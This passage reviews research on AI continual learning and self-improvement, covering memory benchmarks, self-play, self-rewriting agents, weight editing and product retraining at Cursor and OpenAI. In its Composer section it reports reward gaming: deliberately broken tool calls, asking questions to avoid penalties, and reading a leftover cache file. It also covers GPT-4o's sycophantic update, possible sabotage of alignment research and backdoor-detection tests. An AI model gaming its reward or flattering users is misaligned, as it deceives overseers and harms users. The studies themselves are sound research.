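External memory is simpler, because the system only has to save notes and reload them. In *CLIN* (2023), an early example from the Allen Institute for AI, an agent attempted tasks such as growing a plant in a virtual world called ScienceWorld. The agent updated a written memory after each attempt and never changed the model's weights. On repeated attempts at the same task, it scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned by reflecting on its attempts. Memories from old tasks raised its score on the first attempt at a new task by 13 points, and further updates to the memory added another 7.

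Later systems differ mainly in how much they keep and who decides what to keep:

- Full context keeps the whole history of earlier tasks in the model's context, with no selection at all until the space runs out.
- A notepad leaves the selection to the model, which rewrites its own notes at each step and sees them again at the next.
- Mem0 automatically extracts short memories from each step, stores them and retrieves those that seem most relevant to the current one.
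- A skill library stores reusable procedures, such as short scripts.

Other methods rewrite the agent's instructions. ACE maintains a "playbook" of short pieces of advice. In one set-up in the July 2026 comparison, a model reviewed each attempt and marked every existing item as helpful, harmful or neutral, and a second step added new items. GEPA revises the whole instruction text. It has a model analyze what went wrong, produces altered versions, scores them on sample questions and keeps the best for the next round.

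Stored advice can do harm when the system applies it too widely. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a rule for repairing one kind of mistake improved results when the system retrieved it only for the kind of task that had produced it, but worsened them when the system retrieved it for every task. Across 27 sequences of tasks with Qwen models, memory sorted by task beat both a shared memory and no learning. Shared weights have the same problem, since one company's filing rule could affect every other customer, but the problem is much easier to fix in memory because the developer only has to control when the system loads the advice.

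A new note can also break something that used to work. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026), a technical report from the company RELAI, found that automatic improvements to an agent compounded over successive rounds only when the process included "regression control", which guards against changes that damage earlier performance. Without it, the process tended to find shortcuts that did not generalise.

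### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Studies of weights and studies of notes normally use different tests, so their scores aren't comparable. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested eight methods with the same procedure. Each system went through a series of stages in a fixed order and updated itself after each one with its own method. After each update, the researchers tested it on every stage, including those still to come. A drop in scores on earlier stages indicates forgetting, and a rise on later ones suggests that the system has learned something general.

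GEPA and ACE changed only the instructions. Four methods changed all the weights: ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation, reinforcement learning, and SDPO, which trains a model to prefer its own higher-scoring answers. The other two were In-Place TTT and Cartridges. Cartridges compresses a body of text into a block of stored internal state, equivalent to 2,048 tokens, which the system loads before each question. Most tests used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off.

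| What changed between stages | Which method did best |
|---|---|
| The subject: use of software tools, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation, the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three |
| Facts: Wikipedia entries revised between November 2025 and February 2026 | Reinforcement learning, which gained on changed facts without losing unchanged ones |
| A faint trend: company reports from 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation and Cartridges, which held up best on later years |
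| The agent's surroundings: chains of actions in an email program | No single winner; a playbook and fine-tuning each beat no learning |

GEPA forgot the most when the subject changed. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after rewriting its instructions for biology. The scoring may exaggerate this loss, because each subject required a different answer format and answers in the wrong format scored zero. Instructions written for biology could therefore ruin the finance score even if the model was still as good at finance. The test also made GEPA use a single set of instructions across all three subjects, whereas a real product could keep a separate set for each and load the right one, as in the task-specific memory experiment.

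The result on changed facts needs a larger correction because the test in the main experiment was flawed. Many of the Wikipedia edits changed only formatting or wording, and an almost correct answer could earn nothing. On this test, self-distillation appeared to corrupt facts that had not changed, and its score on them fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the final stage, but its score on unchanged ones slipped from 0.32 to 0.26. The researchers call this kind of failure "catastrophic memorizing". When they removed the spurious edits and gave partial credit, the damage from self-distillation disappeared, and most methods left old facts intact but learned no new ones. Reinforcement learning and SDPO did better, both scoring about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, against 0.17 for the untrained model. That is a small gain from one run,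 with around 50 test questions in the original version of each set.

The share-price result is weaker still. After self-distillation, accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. But by the end of the series only one future year was left to test, and it had 50 reports, so 62% means about 31 correct predictions. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The paper gives good reasons why a method that keeps the model close to its earlier version should handle noise better, but 50 reports are too few to show that it does.

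The email test comes closest to ordinary use, because each step depends on what the agent did before. For example, the agent might create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a message. With a playbook, a Qwen model of 32 billion weights completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's completion rate from zero to 40%. These figures don't show whether a playbook or fine-tuning works better, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from successful examples produced by a larger model. Both models still did poorly on long chains, and the fine-tuned one completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

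The paper concludes that prompt-based methods are not enough under most kinds of change and that models need "actual learning" in their weights. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a small model with one evolving set of instructions handles some changes badly. A frontier model may be far better at writing notes and at ignoring those that don't apply. Testing that requires a way to tell whether a strong model learned from its notes or was already good at the task.

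### The gain score

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, address this by running each system twice. The first time, the system works through a series of related tasks and may keep whatever it likes from one to the next. The second time, the researchers wipe its memory before every task. For each task t, the gain is the difference between the two rewards:

gainₜ = rewardₜ with memory − rewardₜ without memory

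A hard question lowers both rewards and a capable model raises both, so most of what remains comes from experience. (A similarly named benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University measures something else. As the research organisation Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page explains, it tests whether a model can reason with new knowledge placed in its context.)

In one of the benchmark's six series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Table names are cryptic, and prices appear in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may send the database up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so the agent has to work out which of its earlier conclusions still hold.

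Suppose an agent needs three queries for the tenth question when it remembers the first nine, and twelve when it doesn't. Its rewards are 12/15 = 0.80 and 3/15 = 0.20, so its gain from memory is 0.60. A stronger agent might also need three queries with memory, but only four without. Its gain is only about 0.07, but the two agents would tie in a ranking by reward alone because both earn 0.80 with memory.

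To combine tasks with different scales, the benchmark divides the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

If the figures for the tenth question were averages and the maximum were 1, the first agent would have achieved 75% of the possible improvement (0.60 out of 0.80), and the stronger agent would have achieved 25%.

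On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with full context has a total reward of 46.2 for one of the six series, of which 26.4 is gain. The same model with ACE scored 19.8, with a gain of only 0.02. Although ACE updated its playbook throughout, the model did almost no better than if it had started afresh every time.

A system that starts out badly can show a larger gain because it has more easy improvements to make. Parth Asawa acknowledges this weakness in the talk transcript *Continual Learning Bench* (Snorkel AI, 2026) and recommends looking at gain, reward and cost together.

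The score is also uninformative when earlier tasks in a series have no bearing on later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore controls the order and content of the tasks. Its controlled series are designed so that an answer, a piece of evidence or a way of working from an early task is useful later, while nothing guarantees this in its uncontrolled series. The researchers measured how much agents gained from experience in coding, research and language tasks. The uncontrolled series barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled series separated them more clearly. On uncontrolled or entirely new tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. A vendor's report that memory "made no difference", or made a large one, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how closely the tasks were related.

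*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison with skill libraries, using 100 connected tasks in each of five fields. Agents generally did better when they kept their library and history than when they started each task afresh, but the gain varied widely between models and fields. The basic comparison doesn't isolate the library's effect, because the agents also kept their earlier context and feedback.

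### Results for frontier models

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory. The best was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full context, which captured 25.4% of the available improvement. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 captured 19.5% with the same method. With GPT-5.4, ACE cost $62.80 per full run and captured 8.6%, while full context cost $18.40 and captured 20.1%.

The paper's headline finding is that keeping everything in context outperforms dedicated memory systems, but a safer conclusion is that elaborate memory did not reliably justify its cost. Full context beat ACE, and it beat the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad captured 9.4% and full context 6.2%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 captured 20.2%, matching full context at almost exactly the same cost, and Mem0 is slightly ahead on gain on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Claude Code, Anthropic's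 coding agent, came close to the best system in the paper and ties with that system on the leaderboard.

Asawa tentatively suggests that once a system has written a belief into its notes, it may become too confident in the belief to revise it when new information arrives. Full context also has problems. In the sales-forecasting series, an agent learned that its forecast was too high, lowered it, learned that the new one was too low, and went back to the first. The benchmark also splits gain into what a system carries over when conditions change and what it picks up once they have changed. GPT-5.4 with full context showed almost no carry-over.

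These results are limited because each series contains only 12 to 120 tasks. A full history is still fairly manageable at that length, but it would not be after a year of work. The researchers also tested no method that changes weights, so the results don't show whether such methods would do better. The leaderboard was also out of date by 25 November 2026, when none of its 12 systems used a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4.

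Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether newer models get better at an obscure board game with practice. Each model plays ten games and can keep notes. Its score is the better of its last two games, out of 21 objectives. To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI also has each model play just two games in a separate run, and subtracts the better of those two scores. In July 2026, the differences were either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained between two and three.

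That is the clearest sign so far that frontier models are getting better at learning through notes, but the scores are sensitive to how the test is set up. Epoch AI has to choose when a model should compress its context into a summary, and for GPT-5.5 the choice between two settings changed the score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. That is as much as most of the models gained from practice. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the skill it wants to measure.

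The game also shows why a high score is poor evidence of learning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped suddenly when it exploited a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card so that the benchmark would reward broader learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) raises a related problem. In its main test, agents work through a long series of workplace tasks and must pass each level to unlock the next. The number of levels completed measures an agent's progress, but a capable agent could complete some levels without learning anything.

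Gains from practice at one game may not carry over to more varied work. An agent can reuse almost all of its notes when it replays the same board, but perhaps very few when it moves to a new research problem. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests this harder case with a sequence of machine-learning research tasks. In each task, an agent forms hypotheses, runs code and chooses a final solution within a fixed budget. The benchmark measures how the memory an agent keeps from earlier tasks affects where it starts, what it tries and how well it does.

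## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

In most of the experiments so far, people designed the learning method and a model learned by it. SEAL, which writes its own study material, is a partial exception. AI systems can also do some of the designing by setting their own exercises, rewriting the software around themselves, doing research on other models, or editing a model's weights directly. People still made important decisions in every experiment below, and what the results prove depends partly on who chose the goal, who graded the work, and whether the improved system carried out the next round of improvement.

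### Self-play with a checker

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code needs many problems with known answers, which people usually write or collect. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write the problems and then try to solve them.

Every problem involves a short Python program, an input, and the program's output for that input. For example, the model might write a program that doubles each number in a list and adds the results, and choose the list 1, 2, 3 as the input. A computer runs the program and records the output, 12. The model then attempts problems in which one of the three pieces is missing. It may have to work out the output, find an input that gives 12, or write a program that turns the given inputs into the given outputs.

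The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. It also earns a reward for setting a useful problem, which depends on the share s of its own attempts at that problem that succeed:

reward for setting the problem = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

reward for setting the problem = 0, if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

Suppose the model tries each problem eight times. The reward is 0 for a problem it always or never solves, 0.25 for one it solves six times, and 0.75 for one it solves twice. The formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, to problems the model solves only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

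Self-play helped larger models more. Versions of the Qwen coding model with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on a combined measure of coding and mathematics. Practising coding also improved mathematics. Two 7-billion-weight models that practised only on their own coding problems gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, while specialised coding models that trained on human-selected problems gained an average of 0.65. "Zero" refers only to the self-play stage, since the Qwen models had already learned from a vast amount of human text in pretraining.

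The researchers chose the three types of problem, the reward formulas and the final benchmarks. The model chose the individual problems, and Python graded the solutions. The gains fed into later rounds because the same updated weights set and solved the next batch, but the training algorithm stayed as the researchers wrote it.

### Why the checker matters

Python checks answers in this set-up by comparing two values, so a persuasive wrong answer earns nothing. Many other systems use a second neural network to score answers, and Zhao and colleagues warn that models can "hack" such networks by finding answers that score well without being good. Kongsilp's simulated online shop had a similar problem when the model judged its own attempts.

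Python can confirm that a problem has an answer, but it does not check whether solving the problem teaches the model anything useful or how the model reached its answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it occasionally produced reasoning that they found concerning, and they called for research on safer training.

The reward formula also suggests how self-play could stall. Once the model solves all the problems it sets itself, it gets no reward for setting them, so further progress depends on inventing problems that are harder but still solvable.

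Self-generated material can also help in pretraining, where there is no answer to check. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, reports that a model with a fixed amount of human text can write additional text that improves its own pretraining. Yang did this without copying from an existing assistant, which matters for any claim of self-improvement because a model that trains on a stronger model's answers may only be catching up with it.

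### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, nobody found a practical way to build one until capable language-model agents appeared. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the proof with a test in the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which works on agents that write software:

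1. The system chooses a "parent" from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent proposes a change to a copy of its own code. It might, for example, add a tool for searching large files.
3. The system tests the new agent.
4. If the new agent passes, it joins the archive and can become a parent. Otherwise, the system discards it.

An archive lets the search follow several lines at once. A change that helps little at first may make a much better change possible a few generations later, and a system that kept only its current best agent would lose the earlier change.

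Zhang and colleagues define self-improvement as a coding task in which an agent modifies its own code. An agent that gets better at programming should therefore also get better at making the next modification, as long as skill on programming tests carries over to the harder job of improving an agent.

However, the agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the researchers set the goal of the search. Most importantly, the underlying language model stayed fixed, because the agents rewrote their own software and not the model's weights. Better tools can help a model use abilities it already has, but they don't give it new ones. A company that reports a similar improvement should therefore say whether it kept the same model throughout.

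Other systems relax some of these limits. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. Another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while it works on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of "clades", each made up of an agent and all its descendants. Judging an agent by its descendants makes sense if the aim is to find good improvers, because the best programmer may not produce the best successors.

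Letting an agent edit the improvement procedure comes closer to recursive self-improvement, but it requires a test that the agent can't edit and a safeguard like the regression control in Wang's experiments.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

Google's AlphaEvolve uses a similar evolutionary search, but it improves a simple program that the user supplies, not its own code. The user also supplies a description of the problem and an evaluator that scores proposed solutions. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model then "mutates" some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best correct ones can be mutated in the next round.

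AlphaEvolve can contribute to self-improvement because Google can give it programs used in developing AI models. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists data-centre scheduling and matrix-multiplication kernels among its applications. A kernel is a small routine that carries out a computation on a chip. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a faster kernel lets a developer train the same model in less time, or a larger one on the same budget. If the next model then powers AlphaEvolve, the faster kernel has contributed to another round of improvement.

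This loop is plausible, but the percentage saved on one kernel is much larger than the percentage saved on training as a whole. If a kernel accounts for 10% of training time and AlphaEvolve cuts its running time by 20%, total training time falls by only 2%. The saving also makes training cheaper without improving how the model learns. To show that AI sped up its own development, Google would need to report the saving across the whole training run and compare it with what its engineers could have achieved in the same time.

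Speed is easy to grade because a developer can time the kernel and check that it still gives the right answers. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a similar use, speeding up computation on encrypted data on Google's chips. There too, a programmer has to write the task instructions and the evaluator before the search begins.

Writing the evaluator can take a lot of work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. If the evaluator leaves out a constraint, it can reward programs that break that constraint. So a report that AI "discovered" a better algorithm may describe the search accurately but omit months of human work on the evaluator.

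### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In August 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules). For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and data for a target model, aiming to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

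The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original target. These tests matter because an agent that optimises for a benchmark can easily find a method that works only on that benchmark.

Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods beat the human ones, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. The study suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

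That conclusion is too broad. The comparison was between the agents' best methods and "one-shot" methods devised by humans, so it doesn't show what the humans could have achieved with repeated attempts. People had also guided the agents a good deal by identifying the failures and building the benchmarks. The result does suggest that agents can be very useful once somebody has turned a safety problem into a score.

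The agents improved the target models, but those gains don't obviously help with another round of improvement, because a model that is less sycophantic or harder to jailbreak isn't necessarily a better researcher. A developer could use the agents to train the agents' successors, but would then have to test whether those successors found better methods than the agents did.

Some alignment problems are much harder to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. The plan could fail because an agent deliberately sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution. The paper focuses mainly on a third possibility, that the research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developers would then release the next generation believing it was safe. The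 ten-failure study doesn't address this concern, because it was deliberately limited to failures that benchmarks can measure.

### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions with no ready-made benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a "shadow evaluation".

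The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Another run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

This design avoids two problems with earlier tests. The agents couldn't look up the answer because the papers were unpublished, and the graders knew the subject far better than a busy conference reviewer would. However, the graders had written the original papers, so they might have preferred work that resembled their own. Two papers are also a very small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The study is good evidence that those agents struggled with those questions, but it doesn't show how often agents fail at research in general.

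Still, the contrast with the alignment experiment shows that agents did well when they could try a method, see a score and try again, but badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. This is also why developers' figures for AI-written code can't be used to measure AI-led research, since an agent may write every line of code for a project that makes no progress.

Part of Yang's thesis describes a system that falls between these two cases and carries out research ideas automatically. Yang compares different idea generators by running their ideas through the same system, and reports that AI can search a larger range of learning methods than people could explore by hand. As with AlphaEvolve, this works best where an experiment can quickly show which idea is better.

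### How GPT-6 Astra edited another model's weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. It is the primary source for reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, can usefully edit another model's weights.

The MIT team's main example was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights that tended to repeat itself. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the post, 85 of 96 early test answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. The team gave Astra a Python environment where it could read and change the weights. Astra could also run the model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds, but could not train it.

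Astra traced the repetition to a signal from two of the model's feed-forward blocks and weakened that signal. The edit changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total.

| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

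The MATH-500 score rose by about 40 points, while the share of answers that hit the limit fell by about 60 points. Letting the model finish its answers could therefore account for the whole gain. A control experiment supports this explanation. Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, rarely got stuck in loops, and Astra's edits raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The MIT team concluded that editing can remove an obstacle to using abilities a model already has, but may not be able to create new abilities.

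The researchers chose the model and the tests, and Astra found the fault and designed the repair. Astra itself stayed the same, so the gain did not feed into another round of improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* points out that the models Astra repaired were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

The day after the post appeared, a team at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day attempt to reproduce its results. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reproduced several of the other experiments but relied on outside critics for the Qwen result. One critic, Curtis Pyke, found that the gain shrank sharply under other sampling settings, which control how a model chooses each token. Changing those settings may stop some of the repetition without any edit to the weights, so a fair test would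 compare the edited model with the original at its best settings. Goworek and colleagues also note that the MIT team ran most of its tests only once and did not test recursive self-improvement.

### Repairs without a language model

A successful repair doesn't show that the model needed to understand the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find a helpful edit by search. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, replaces the language model with a fixed procedure that measures the weights and internal signals, computes a candidate edit with standard linear algebra, and tests it. If the edit doesn't help enough, or damages other abilities too much, the procedure restores the original weights. Yao's automatic method for choosing a repair scored 83.3%, compared with 33.3% for a language model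 with 27 billion weights and the same tools.

One of Yao's repairs addresses the same fault as the Qwen edit. It uses eight practice answers to find the internal signals that accompany repetitive reasoning, then makes the model more likely to stop reasoning when they appear. Although the practice answers were all in mathematics, an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model with one such edit scored 84.2% on a programming test, 14.6 points better than forcing the model to stop. The result depends on which practice answers are used. Edits from only three of five sets passed Yao's checks, and those edits averaged 75.4%, 5.8 points better than forcing a stop.

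Yao also gives a mathematical reason why such repairs have limits. Suppose a developer edits one linear layer of a model and leaves everything before it unchanged. The smallest possible squared error is

‖(I − Π)Y‖²

where Y is the set of outputs the developer wants, and Π keeps only the part of Y that the layer can produce from the signals it receives. The rest, (I − Π)Y, is out of reach. For example, if the earlier layers send identical signals for two questions, the edited layer has to give both the same output. If the right outputs are 0 and 1, the best compromise is 0.5 for each, with a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. No edit to that layer can do better. The Gemma result fits this picture, although it doesn't prove that this limit was the cause.

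### A model that edits itself

The Illinois experiment comes closer to literal self-improvement because the model edited its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan and colleagues gave the model its graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model diagnosed a failure, changed the weights behind it, and tested the change on practice problems. The researchers supplied the problems and the grades.

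Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions, but the gains may not have accumulated. If these are the eight sessions that The Rio Times described, each started from the original weights, so no session built on the one before, and accuracy never fell because the model could withdraw its failures. A test of whether gains compound would start each session from the last edited model and check that model's other abilities each time.

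Fan and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can sometimes find a useful edit to itself without a larger model's help. They consider self-rewriting "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement", but the experiment doesn't show that it is necessary, because systems can also improve through training, better software and research on successors.

### How well models understand weights

Astra can also write a small neural network from scratch. The MIT team asked it for one that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout, and the resulting network scored 517. A network of the same design trained with reinforcement learning scored 25. When Goworek and colleagues tried this, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, but they suspect that the comparison network was poorly tuned. Another study reports a score of about 679 for a tuned version of the same reinforcement learning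 method, although its scoring may differ.

Astra's network was an ordinary program encoded in weights. It predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated it back into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested.

This approach works less well when nobody can write down simple rules for the task. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without access to the images. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Matching each image to the closest average digit image gave 82.0%, and ordinary training gave 96.7%. Language is much harder to reduce to rules than Breakout, so these results give little reason to expect hand-written weights to replace training for language models.

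Reading weights has similar limits. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them so that a secret keyword would make them write gibberish. Astra had to find the poisoned model in a pair by reading the weights, without running any code. It succeeded in all ten attempts when the team poisoned the model throughout training. When the team poisoned a finished model with a little extra training, Astra succeeded in seven of ten, which could easily be luck. It never identified the keyword or its effect.

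An AI system that edits its successor would need to predict what else each edit will change. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests models on reading, repairing and writing weights under strict limits on trial and error, found that the models cannot yet repair large language models precisely enough to avoid serious side effects. Cost may be another obstacle, as Goworek and colleagues suspect that paying a frontier model to construct weights could cost more than training a small network from scratch, which would remove much of the reason to do it.

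## What released products reveal

One way to check whether any of these methods has reached customers is to look at products whose makers say they learn from use. Cursor, a program for writing software with AI help, is one of the best documented. Its developers have described how they retrain two of their models on users' behaviour and some of the problems they ran into.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab feature predicts what a programmer will do next and, if the prediction seems likely enough to be right, shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Tab runs on every user action and handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of which suggestions programmers accept. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company uses that record for reinforcement learning.

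The reward has to discourage bad suggestions without discouraging all suggestions. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer's chance of accepting is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual formula also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

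Training follows a rule called the policy gradient:

∇J = average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. The rule adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The rule is valid only if the actions came from the model being trained. Once the weights change, the old data comes from an earlier model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can collect data for the next step. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

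The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures describe comparable use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30, but they would reject about 49 instead of 70. Seeing fewer unwanted suggestions helps users concentrate, but it doesn't show that the model got better at writing code.

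An outsider could check the reported drop by replaying the same editing session on both versions and counting the suggestions, but this wouldn't show how Cursor achieved it. Jain describes a 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model to score each suggestion and hid any that scored below 15%. A filter like that could produce fewer and better suggestions without changing the main model's weights. The evidence that Tab's weights changed is Cursor's own description.

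### Composer

Composer is Cursor's model for longer jobs that involve reading and editing files and running commands. Most of its training happens before release. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions that resemble real ones.

A simulated session can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but simulating the programmer is much harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a further stage that addresses this by learning from real users. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights and checks the new version on a set of tests, including one drawn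 from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing important has become worse, Cursor releases the new version. A round takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The test is good evidence that the change in version caused these differences, because new customers or easier projects should affect both groups alike. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. They also don't publish the results of their checks for lost abilities, so outsiders can't tell how much Composer forgets.

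Composer also learned to exploit its reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken tool call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures. In another case, Composer avoided penalties for bad edits by asking clarifying questions instead of editing. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and it changed the reward again.

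Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain. They add that the reward must capture what users want. In both of these cases it didn't, and engineers had to correct the reward. Their intervention may be the main difference between Cursor's system and Kongsilp's simulated shop, where nobody stepped in as the model got worse.

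It's also unclear how much of Composer's progress comes from its users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits that version's gains to more training, harder simulated tasks and a form of self-distillation, and doesn't mention learning from live use. In this self-distillation, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, training inserts a list of the available tools at that point, and the copy with the list teaches the copy without it. So at least one laboratory method, self-distillation, has reached a product, but as part of training before release.

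Composer also cheated in simulated training. Some tasks required it to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, and in one, it recovered a missing function's description from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this with monitoring tools.

Composer pools what it learns, so all its users share the result. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations. The startup Trajectory already offers something similar, according to Inc. Russia. Its customers connect an open model to their own applications, and the platform retrains the model on feedback from its work. The legal AI company Harvey reportedly uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. These claims come from the startup and don't include a measured gain.

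Cursor's five-hour cycle may also no longer apply to the model a customer is using. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents. In November 2026, several demonstrations on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, used Grok 4.7. Training a new model on stored records is another way to learn from use, but it can take months rather than hours.

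### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has also trained on user feedback, with a worse result. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

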